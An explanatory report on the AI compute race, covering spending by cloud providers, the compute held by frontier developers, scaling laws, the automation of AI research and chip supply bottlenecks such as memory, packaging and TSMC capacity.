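# The compute race among AI developers and chip suppliers: why it is hard to stop and what it means for safety

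## What a compute race is and who is in it

In a compute race, AI developers compete to get more computing power than their rivals, and to get it sooner. They use this computing power, called compute, to train and run AI models. For more than a decade, developers have made models more capable largely by scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more compute. The race is most intense at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the few companies that build them. The race concerns people who work on AI safety because a developer that fears falling behind has a reason to continue even when its safety work isn't ready.

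### Compute, its units and its uses

People count compute in operations, chips, electric power or money, and it is easy to get lost between them.

Training a model takes a certain number of operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A developer's capacity is the rate at which it can perform operations, and it is measured in chips. The usual unit is the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022, which performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. So 100,000 H100s running for a month at 40% of their peak perform roughly 10^26 operations. Newer chips are faster, and analysts convert them into "H100 equivalents" by comparing peak speeds.

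Power capacity is a useful measure of compute because developers sometimes disclose it when they don't disclose their chips. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said the data centres it rents had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, converts this into about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. This ratio changes over time because each generation of chips does more work per watt. In 2025, OpenAI's power capacity tripled while its compute grew about fourfold.

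Money is the trickiest unit because it can be spent on renting compute or buying it. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion renting cloud compute in 2025, whereas Amazon's spending on data centres buys machines that it will own and rent out for years. Adding a developer's rent to its cloud provider's purchases counts the same machines twice.

Developers use compute for training, experiments and serving. Training is the long run, on many thousands of chips at once, that produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. For each training run, researchers also run a great many experiments, mostly smaller, to try out new methods and data. Most of these never turn into a product. Serving, also called inference, is running the finished model for users. Training a model is largely a one-off use of compute, but serving uses more with every question users ask, and the total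 can be very large. Meta told investors in October 2026 that Muse, its new AI product, is "very compute-intensive to run", and that it hoped to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

Many chips can handle training, experiments and serving, so a developer with spare serving capacity at night can use it to run experiments. Developers earn revenue from serving, and they spend money on training and experiments now to get a better model later.

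### The chain from chip to user

The supply chain starts with chip designers. Nvidia is by far the largest, and Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, the TPU and Trainium. Designers mostly outsource manufacturing, above all to the Taiwanese company TSMC. The chips then go to cloud providers, which own data centres and rent out the computing power in them. The big ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Newer firms known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, mainly rent out AI chips.

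The frontier developers are the next link. According to Epoch AI, the five with the most compute in the world are probably OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Having the most compute doesn't guarantee having the best models. China has its own developers, including DeepSeek, which publishes its models' trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run them.

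Investors fund the race by buying shares and, increasingly, by lending. Governments subsidise the companies in it, buy from them, and restrict who may have the chips, but they mostly don't build at the same scale. The European Commission's €20 billion InvestAI initiative is meant to establish "gigafactories" with 100,000 AI chips each. By comparison, OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

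Several companies have more than one role in this chain. Google designs chips, runs a cloud business, builds frontier models and owns part of Anthropic, a competitor that rents its chips. Amazon also designs chips, rents compute to Anthropic and owns part of it. Microsoft rents compute to OpenAI and owns a stake in it. Meta builds data centres mainly for itself, but since late 2025 it has also signed large deals to rent from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX, which owns xAI, began renting out compute in 2026, when Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of a second site. OpenAI and Anthropic depend most on other companies' data centres.

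### How much the companies spend

The standard measure of the race is capital expenditure, the money companies spend on long-lived assets, in this case mainly data centres and the chips inside them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles what the four biggest spenders told investors when they reported quarterly results. The Microsoft figure for July to September comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

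| Company | Expected 2026 total, as of January | Expected 2026 total, as of October | Spent July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $78.7bn |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $51.4bn |
| Microsoft | over $140bn (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn | $45.2bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | $34.9bn |
| All four | over $640bn | $720–740bn | about $210bn |

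In those three months the four companies spent 84% as much as they had in all of 2024. Microsoft's October figure was $5 billion lower than its July figure, but the company attributed the drop to late deliveries of capacity from other firms, not to a change in its plans.

Other totals for the same year are higher, mostly because they cover more companies. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives as much as $828 billion for five US technology companies. The market research firm TrendForce counted nine companies, four of them Chinese (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu), and reached $957 billion, as reported in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

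None of these exactly measures spending on AI. Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, economists at Goldman Sachs, pointed out in August 2026 that the usual total for the big US cloud companies leaves out private firms and most of Asia. It also includes spending unrelated to AI, since these companies were already investing more than $150 billion a year before the boom. After correcting both errors, they estimated AI investment in 2026 at $1.02 trillion worldwide, including $581 billion in the United States, according to *8000亿资本开支不是顶？* (卜, 2026). Two cross-checks, one from company profits and one from trade data, came within 5% of the worldwide figure.

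Spending forecasts for 2027 exceed $1 trillion even for the smallest group of companies. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. The investment bank Jefferies found that the average analyst forecast for the big four was $1.04 trillion in early November, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). Goldman Sachs expected $1.2 trillion for five US companies, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026), and TrendForce forecast over $1.5 trillion for its nine companies.

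These forecasts depend on companies being able to fund their plans. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left over after its investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the spending race may peak in 2026, or at least pause, as lenders grow warier.

### How much compute the frontier developers have

Spending shows how fast the stock of compute is growing, but not who gets to use it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated who could use it at the end of 2025, but warned that the estimates were "more tentative than our standard data work".

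By then chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents in all. Not all of them were running, since installation takes time. About 16 million were in operation if the delay between sale and use is three months, and about 12 million if it is six. The estimates that follow are uncertain for the same reason.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | OpenAI's disclosure of 1.9 GW |
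| Anthropic | probably 1 million or more | an internal OpenAI memo (1.4 GW); an Amazon campus in Indiana with about 500,000 |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | two data centres in Memphis, plus smaller sites |
| Google DeepMind | perhaps just under 2 million | a guess at its share of the 4 million or so that Google had running |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | outside estimates of Meta's split between frontier AI and its feeds and advertising |

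The evidence is weaker for the lower rows of the table, and the Anthropic row rests partly on what a competitor believed. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 3 to 4 million, or 20% to 30% of the world's working total, depending on the delay. The Google and Meta labs add roughly 15%. Cloud providers also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and counting that might add another 5%. So the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's supply. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, video and image generation, science, and social media recommendation systems.

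That share is smaller than talk of a race among a few labs might suggest, but it was growing. OpenAI's compute was increasing about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold. To show what would happen if that continued, Epoch AI supposes that the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. After *t* years their share is 0.20 × (4/3)^*t*, which passes 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in five. At that point they can't grow faster than the chip industry does, because other buyers have little compute left for them to bid away. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, but the direction looks right for 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times its 2025 bill.

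### Whether "arms race" is the right name

In an arms race, each side's build-up gives the other a reason to build up, and what counts is having more than the other side rather than having some fixed amount. Heavy spending by rivals, which is common in many industries, is not enough to make a competition an arms race.

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and pacifist, turned the first half of this into mathematics in the 1930s. In his model a country's stock of arms, *x*, changes at the rate

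d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

where *y* is the rival's stock, *k* is how strongly the country reacts to it, *a* is the drag from the cost of its own arms, and *g* is whatever would make it arm even if the rival had nothing. The model is crude, but it is handy here, because for data centres *g* is mostly paying customers. The question about the label is then how much of the spending comes from *g* and how much from *k*.

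Much of it clearly comes from *g*. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply", and Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year. Companies with customers waiting would build data centres even without rivals. Customers also gain from the rivalry, as they do in any working market, because they get better models and developers have a reason to make them cheaper. If all the cloud providers halved their building plans, many customers would wait longer and pay more, whereas two countries could each scrap half their missiles without either becoming less safe.

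The Colossus deal is also hard to square with a pure arms race. Armies don't rent their tanks to the enemy. xAI handed a large data centre to a direct competitor for money, which is what one would expect from a firm that cares about income as well as rank. (It was also planning a big expansion of its second site, so it had hardly left the field.)

But *k* isn't zero either. Meta is the clearest case. By its own account, it launched its first frontier model only in the third quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026). Well before that, Mark Zuckerberg was promising recruits "industry-leading levels of compute", a promise about Meta's position relative to other developers. Compute is also in short supply, so when one developer takes more, less is left for the others. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

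How closely the buildup of compute resembles an arms race depends on what the compute is for. Serving models to customers looks like ordinary business, where more capacity means more satisfied users regardless of what competitors do. Training and experiments are closer to an arms race, since each developer wants a better model than its rivals, and a model loses much of its value once a rival has a better one. Capital expenditure figures combine the two uses, so they don't show how much compute goes to each. The race could be bad overall even if customers benefit, because an unsafe model could harm people who never bought anything. It is a separate question whether the developers would all prefer a slower race, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

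The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objects to the label for a different reason. It says people aligned with the industry have used talk of an AI arms race between the United States and China since the mid-2010s to fend off regulation, including a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. More recently, the same talk has helped the companies win subsidies and official support, and has made them look too strategically important to be allowed to fail. OpenAI even argued that letting developers train on copyrighted work is a matter of national security.

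This is a good reason to check who is speaking when someone says that a race leaves no choice. A story that suits a company can still be true, though, so this isn't evidence that the race is imaginary. Washington's use of race talk to justify restricting chip exports also complicates the institute's own account, because the restrictions cost Nvidia and Oracle sales and left both deeply unhappy. Nvidia has since urged other governments to build "sovereign AI", meaning national AI systems on home soil, which would need a great many chips.

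## Why each developer wants more compute than its rivals

### From compute to capability

Developers buy compute because it makes models better, and for one stage of training they can predict fairly well by how much. In that stage, called pre-training, a model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Researchers score the predictions with a number called the loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that really come next. A scaling law is a formula for the loss:

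*L* = *E* + (*C*₀/*C*)^*α*

Here *C* is training compute, *C*₀ is a constant researchers fit to their results, and *α* sets how steeply the loss falls. *E* is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. The rest, *L* − *E*, is the reducible loss.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found an *α* of about 0.05, using a simpler formula without *E*. If *α* is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining reducible loss by another 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

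A small fall in a model's loss can go with a big change in what the model can do, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and many tokens are easy to predict. The hard ones include the last line of a calculation.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests. So the scaling law describes a particular way of training, and a better way can produce a better model with the same compute.

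Those two papers are now history, because developers have since added a second large use of training compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as maths problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put the increase in this compute between two OpenAI models, o1 and o3, at more than tenfold. They then spent over 400,000 chip-hours finding out what such compute buys. The share of problems a model solves, *R*, followed an S-shaped curve:

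*R* = *R*₀ + (*R*max − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*s*)

*R*₀ is the starting score, *R*max the ceiling, *C*mid the compute needed for half the total gain, and *s* the steepness. The curve, fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, closely predicted the second half. The ceiling depends on the method. Using higher-precision arithmetic in the model's last layer, for example, raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

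Most reinforcement learning runs stop well short of the ceiling. In that range, a simpler curve works, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested both curves and found them highly reliable in maths up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but less reliable for coding and planning. The pre-training laws can be extrapolated much further, so developers scaling up reinforcement learning are partly guessing.

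Developers may also be getting little improvement for the compute they put into reinforcement learning. The philosopher Toby Ord compared OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and found in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that matching the gain from 100 times more compute at answering time typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* suggests a reason. On a hard task, a model might write a million tokens and then learn only whether it passed or failed, which gives it on the order of a millionth as much information per operation as pre-training does.

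Epoch AI replied that the data behind Ord's comparison are limited, that methods have probably become more efficient since o3, and that reinforcement learning also lets models do things they couldn't do before, however long they thought. Even if Ord is right, developers will still need extra chips, but for answering questions instead of for training.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute gave models ten to a thousand times the usual token budgets, along with repeated attempts (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Scores rose substantially in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and some other areas, and less elsewhere. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. A developer with more chips can therefore get better results from the same model on some tasks by letting it work for longer.

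All these curves flatten when plotted against money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for a frontier training run costs about $500 million and projects $1–10 billion for the next generation. It warns that companies may cut back sharply if revenue doesn't follow. But even with diminishing returns, a developer still has a reason to outspend its rivals if customers choose whichever model is better.

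### What extra compute buys

Final training runs take up only a small part of research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to the final training runs of its released models. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and unreleased models. So a developer with twice the research compute can try far more ideas each month.

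A developer with more compute can also test methods at a more useful size. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods look better than others in small tests but worse in large ones. A university group with a few chips may pick the wrong method and never find out. A frontier developer without enough compute for good tests may waste a large training run on the wrong method.

More chips also let a developer release models sooner. A training run that takes a month on 100,000 chips would take about two weeks on 200,000 if the work divided perfectly, though in practice it takes slightly longer. The best model changes every few months, so a release about two weeks earlier is a useful advantage.

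Once a model is released, the developer's supply of chips limits how many people can use it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and its spending on compute reportedly rose from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. Developers use revenue to buy more chips, which let them serve more users and train the next model. A developer short of chips has to limit usage, raise prices or run fewer experiments.

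Developers also quickly reassign chips when they block one use. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its new model Astra for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that other models took up about 85% of the freed chips.

### When AI does the research

Until recently, a developer with plenty of chips could still run short of good researchers, who are scarce and whom chips can't easily replace. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, would change this. The same chips could then run both the experiments and the AI agents that design them. In the extreme case, AI agents would do all the research, and the developer with the most compute could run the most agents.

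Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that in this limit the pace of progress would depend entirely on compute and on how efficiently AI systems learn to use it. The company's own figures show its work moving in that direction. In May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. In a survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent said AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

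It also gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

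Choosing a research direction is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models for the next step. Its best model gave a better answer than the human 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The 64% alone would be misleading, because Anthropic chose those moments for the researchers' mistakes.

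OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organisation was by then using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Agents still needed help, and people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%.

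None of these figures says how much faster AI itself is improving. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that one would have to separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and of extra compute, and that the results only show up once a new model exists. There is also a simple reason for the total gain to be smaller than the gain in any one task, known as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole goes faster by

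1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI made 80% of research ten times faster, research as a whole would go only about 3.6 times faster, because the remaining 20% would take up most of the time. Anthropic already has this problem because its people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. In experiments, compute is often the bottleneck.

That makes it important to know whether AI can get more out of each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this directly in *TasteVal* by giving models eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist attacks. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at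 each task set the standard. A model that reached the expert's score in 10 hours when the expert had needed 20 got a multiplier of two.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's. The multiplier of frontier models had doubled every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that. If the result holds for research in general, better AI judgement is worth as much to a developer as a big delivery of chips, and it multiplies what the developer can do with the chips it already has.

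There are good reasons to doubt that it carries over so neatly. The tasks ran on one chip and came with clear, quick scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half. The final scores, ignoring the compute it took to reach them, had doubled only every 14.6 months, and this trend showed no acceleration. Models were getting to good results much sooner, in other words, but the results themselves weren't improving any faster than before. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a truly new component. (Neither did any of the human experts' submissions, which makes this less damning than it sounds.)

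Models also do worse when they have to pick the idea. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with what human researchers went on to publish, and the models reached only 18% of the human level at matching those ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for a human expert. Both tests take human preferences as the standard, so a model with good but unusual ideas would score badly. In blind reviews for *IdeaTaste*, though, experts rated the unusual ideas lowest. Anthropic responds that big new ideas are rare in AI anyway, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

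AI might soon speed up AI research. If it does, a lead of a few months could grow by itself, because the leader would have better AI systems to do its research and would use them to build even better ones. Both the lead and the chips would then be worth more than when people did all the work. On this reasoning, the worst time to fall behind is just before the speedup begins. Even a developer that puts the chance of a speedup at only one in five may not want to risk being behind.

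Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were both "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Anthropic wrote that whoever continues while the others pause "could inherit the lead".

But the advantages of a lead in AI tend to spread to rivals. Anyone can now pay to have Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments, including Anthropic's rivals if Anthropic's terms allow it. A developer has exclusive use of its best model for AI research only until it releases that model or someone else builds one as good.

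### How fast a lead decays

Developers' ideas reach rivals in several ways. Some developers publish them, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with their recipe for Chinchilla, and after that everyone could stop training models that were too big. Other ideas leak as rumours. Denain and Wu add that just knowing that something is possible helps a rival put its effort in the right place.

Distillation is more direct. A developer sends many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. The answers carry some of what the rival's model learned in expensive training, but the copier pays only for the questions and a much cheaper training run. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude this way.

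Compute helps developers attract researchers, who take what they know with them when they change jobs. In late 2025 Meta promised researchers compute and offered them enormous pay packages, and it had its first frontier model less than a year later. Meta already had many chips and years of experience with AI, so a newcomer that spent as much should expect to take longer.

Open-weight models help everyone, because a follower can start from a published model and skip most of the pre-training. In May 2026 Epoch AI described open-weight models from DeepSeek and others as "not too far behind" in quality. At the end of the year the best of them still trailed the best closed models by some months.

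How much a few months' lead matters depends on the measure. The table shows how far behind a rival would be if it followed the leader's exact path six months later. The first row uses METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete, with the trend Anthropic reported in June 2026. The other two rows use the trends from TasteVal.

| Measure | Frontier models double it every | A rival six months behind has |
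|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks that a model can complete | 4 months | 35% of the leader's |
| Efficiency with experimental compute | 3.0 months | 25% of the leader's |
| Final score on research tasks | 14.6 months | 75% of the leader's |

The second row is the least certain. The confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, so the rival could be anywhere from 9% to 44%. Even so, the rows differ widely. A six-month gap may look minor to a customer who only wants a good final answer, but it could be a factor of four for a developer trying to automate its own research.

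More compute can make up some of that time. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, it became 1.38 times as efficient, which equals about 1.4 months of progress. Each run cost 53% more, and the result was uncertain enough that the true gain could have been nothing.

Judging by what followers spend, catching up is much cheaper than leading. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over a year and Z.ai $216 million, against OpenAI's $5 billion. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) puts the cost of reinforcement learning at $2.6 million for the larger of two versions of a model by the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, excluding pre-training and all the experiments. Followers would presumably put more of their budget into final training runs, because the leaders have already done much of the exploring. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain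 and Wu don't think three companies are enough to draw a conclusion.

### Whether efficiency makes the race pointless

Better methods keep cutting the compute needed for any given result, and these methods spread between developers. This is a reason to wait, since a small number of chips will do in two years what takes a huge number this year. If a follower can get close to the leaders for a few percent of the cost, the hundreds of billions the leaders spend start to look unwise.

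The scaling laws give part of the answer. Suppose a new method makes every operation worth *e* times as much as before, and that everyone adopts it. The leader's compute is now worth *eC*₁ and the follower's *eC*₂. Under the pre-training law, the leader's reducible loss is a fraction

(*eC*₁)^−*α* / (*eC*₂)^−*α* = (*C*₂/*C*₁)^*α*

of the follower's, and *e* has dropped out. A leader with ten times the compute has an 11% lower reducible loss before the discovery and an 11% lower reducible loss after it. The simple rule for reinforcement learning gives the same result, since the gap in scores depends only on the ratio of the two companies' compute. Followers move up, but so does the leader.

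On an S-shaped curve, by contrast, efficiency pushes both companies towards the same ceiling, and the gap between them closes until someone finds a method with a higher ceiling. Finding such a method takes a lot of experiments, so companies still need compute, though a clever small team could get there first.

The objection is much stronger for tasks with a fixed standard. Once a cheap model can sort a bank's letters correctly, for example, the bank has no reason to pay for a better one. Efficiency gains bring more such tasks within reach of followers and drive the price down. (They also mean that a secret project needs fewer chips.) A developer that sold only such services would do well to wait and copy. Frontier developers have bet on work where further improvement stays valuable, such as long programming jobs and AI research itself, and Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 suggests that many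 customers will pay more for better models.

Copying also makes a company dependent on its rivals. The company will fall behind if they stop publishing their ideas, block distillation (training on their models' answers) or keep their best models for their own use. If AI research becomes automated, the leaders will have more reason to do all three.

Efficiency gains have not so far reduced the leading developers' demand for chips. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and training methods have improved too. If developers only wanted to reach a fixed level of capability, their compute bills should have been falling, but OpenAI expected its bill to triple in 2026.

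## How chip makers supply and ration the race

In 2026, AI developers wanted more compute than the supply chain could deliver. Forecasts from Nvidia's customers implied that its sales would double in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. In its August earnings call, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia forecast growth of only about 70% because it couldn't secure enough supply for more. On those figures, buyers would get about 85% of what they had asked for. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia had raised its growth forecast to about 75% by November, still short of doubling.

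### From design to data centre

Nvidia, AMD and Google design their own AI chips, and Broadcom helps other companies, including Google, turn their designs into chips that a factory can make. The shortage is in factory capacity, most of which the designers share, rather than in designs. Nvidia alone has new generations planned for 2027 and 2028. A good new chip from AMD gives buyers more choice, but it competes for the same production lines as Nvidia's.

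Factories make chips by projecting patterns of light onto a disc of silicon, one layer at a time. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. TSMC said in October 2026 that chip-making tools were still in short supply, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*.

TSMC itself is the next bottleneck. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that almost all AI companies work with TSMC (郑, 2026). In July TSMC raised its planned capital expenditure for 2026 to $60–64 billion, above the $53.6 billion that analysts had expected (S&P Global, 2026). It is building nearly 20 factories and expects its output of 2-nanometre chips, its most advanced, to double in 2027, but it still expects supply to be tighter that year than in 2026. The semiconductor analyst Lu Hsing-chih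 doubts that even spending nearly $100 billion a year would be enough (黃, 2026).

Before a finished processor can be used, a factory must mount it close to its memory on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC leads in this step too, and Nvidia is adding capacity at two other companies, Amkor and SPIL. The processor and memory sit above a substrate, a small board that carries signals and power. Under a multiyear agreement with Nvidia, the Taiwanese firm Kinsus will expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia more than 3.5-fold.

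The worst shortage in 2026 was of memory. A processor can only calculate as fast as data reaches it, so AI chips have stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make these stacks in large volumes. Nvidia told investors in August that memory prices had risen more than it had expected and would rise further in 2027. It cut its forecast gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, from about 75% to 71–72% for the quarter ending in January, and planned to raise its own prices after that. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* also attributes slower consumer PC sales partly to expensive memory.

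Thousands of chips in a data centre have to exchange results quickly, which takes switches and cables. Nvidia and Broadcom supply much of this equipment. Nvidia's networking sales rose 18% in one quarter, as fast as its data-centre sales overall, so networking probably didn't hold deliveries back.

Many utilities and plant builders supply electric power, and no single company controls it, but the supply is slow to expand. The head of Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, named power, permits and skilled labour as limits on construction (Thoelcke, 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*).

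The table shows how long it takes to add capacity. The Tainan dates come from 张, in *台积电法说会*.

| Step | Addition | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | a machine from ASML | 12–18 months for delivery (2025 figure), about 2 years until it is fully productive |
| Fabrication | TSMC's extra 3-nanometre factory in Tainan | announced October 2026, production in the first half of 2028 |
| Substrates | Kinsus's new capacity for Nvidia | announced November 2026, first output in the second half of 2027, full addition in the third quarter of 2028 |
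| Land, power and building | a large data centre site | often 2–3 years |
| Electricity | a large US power plant | 2–6 years in the past |

A new memory factory takes about as long to build as any other advanced chip factory. Almost no part of the supply chain can expand much in under a year, so if a developer wants chips in 2028, someone has to order the parts in 2026.

### How suppliers ration scarce chips

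A supplier with too few chips can raise prices until enough buyers give up. Cloud providers have done some of this. Oracle renewed expiring contracts at a 20% premium, and CoreWeave's prices for older Nvidia chips rose 30–50% in one quarter, according to Thoelcke. But Nvidia and TSMC still had more orders than they could fill at the prices they charged, so they also had to decide who got what, and when.

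Customers secure much of the chip supply through long-term reservations. Amazon has arranged for 2 million Nvidia chips to arrive between August 2026 and July 2028, and the cloud provider CoreWeave was "largely sold out through 2027". Nvidia also reserves parts and capacity from its own suppliers. These commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, mainly because of memory, and to $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). About 96% of the July total falls due by January 2029, though some agreements run to the end of the decade.

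Rivals can't use capacity that one company has reserved. AMD, for example, can't use the production lines that Kinsus dedicates to Nvidia. A developer that signs early for a data centre's worth of chips leaves fewer for its rivals, which gives them a reason to sign even earlier. SiliconANGLE now advises ordinary companies to make multiyear commitments for specific quantities, because certainty of supply is worth more than a small discount.

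Shortages also give buyers a reason to ask for more than they need. Suppose a supplier has 160,000 chips and shares them out in proportion to orders, and two developers need 100,000 each. If both order honestly, each gets 80,000. If one of them orders 150,000 instead, it gets

160,000 × 150,000 / (150,000 + 100,000) = 96,000

and its rival gets 64,000. The rival's obvious reply is to order 150,000 as well. Both are then back at 80,000, but the supplier now sees orders for 300,000 chips when the real need is 200,000. Any rule that gives larger deliveries for larger orders has this effect.

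Some of the reported demand for AI chips appears to be inflated. The television presenter Jim Cramer said CoreWeave's chief executive had told him the company was ten times oversubscribed for 2027. A developer that needs one data centre may well ask several cloud providers for it, and each will count the whole request. Nvidia's shortage is also smaller than it sounds. Customers' forecasts implied 100% growth, and Nvidia first expected to deliver 70%. If customers had inflated their forecasts by about 18%, that alone would explain the difference.

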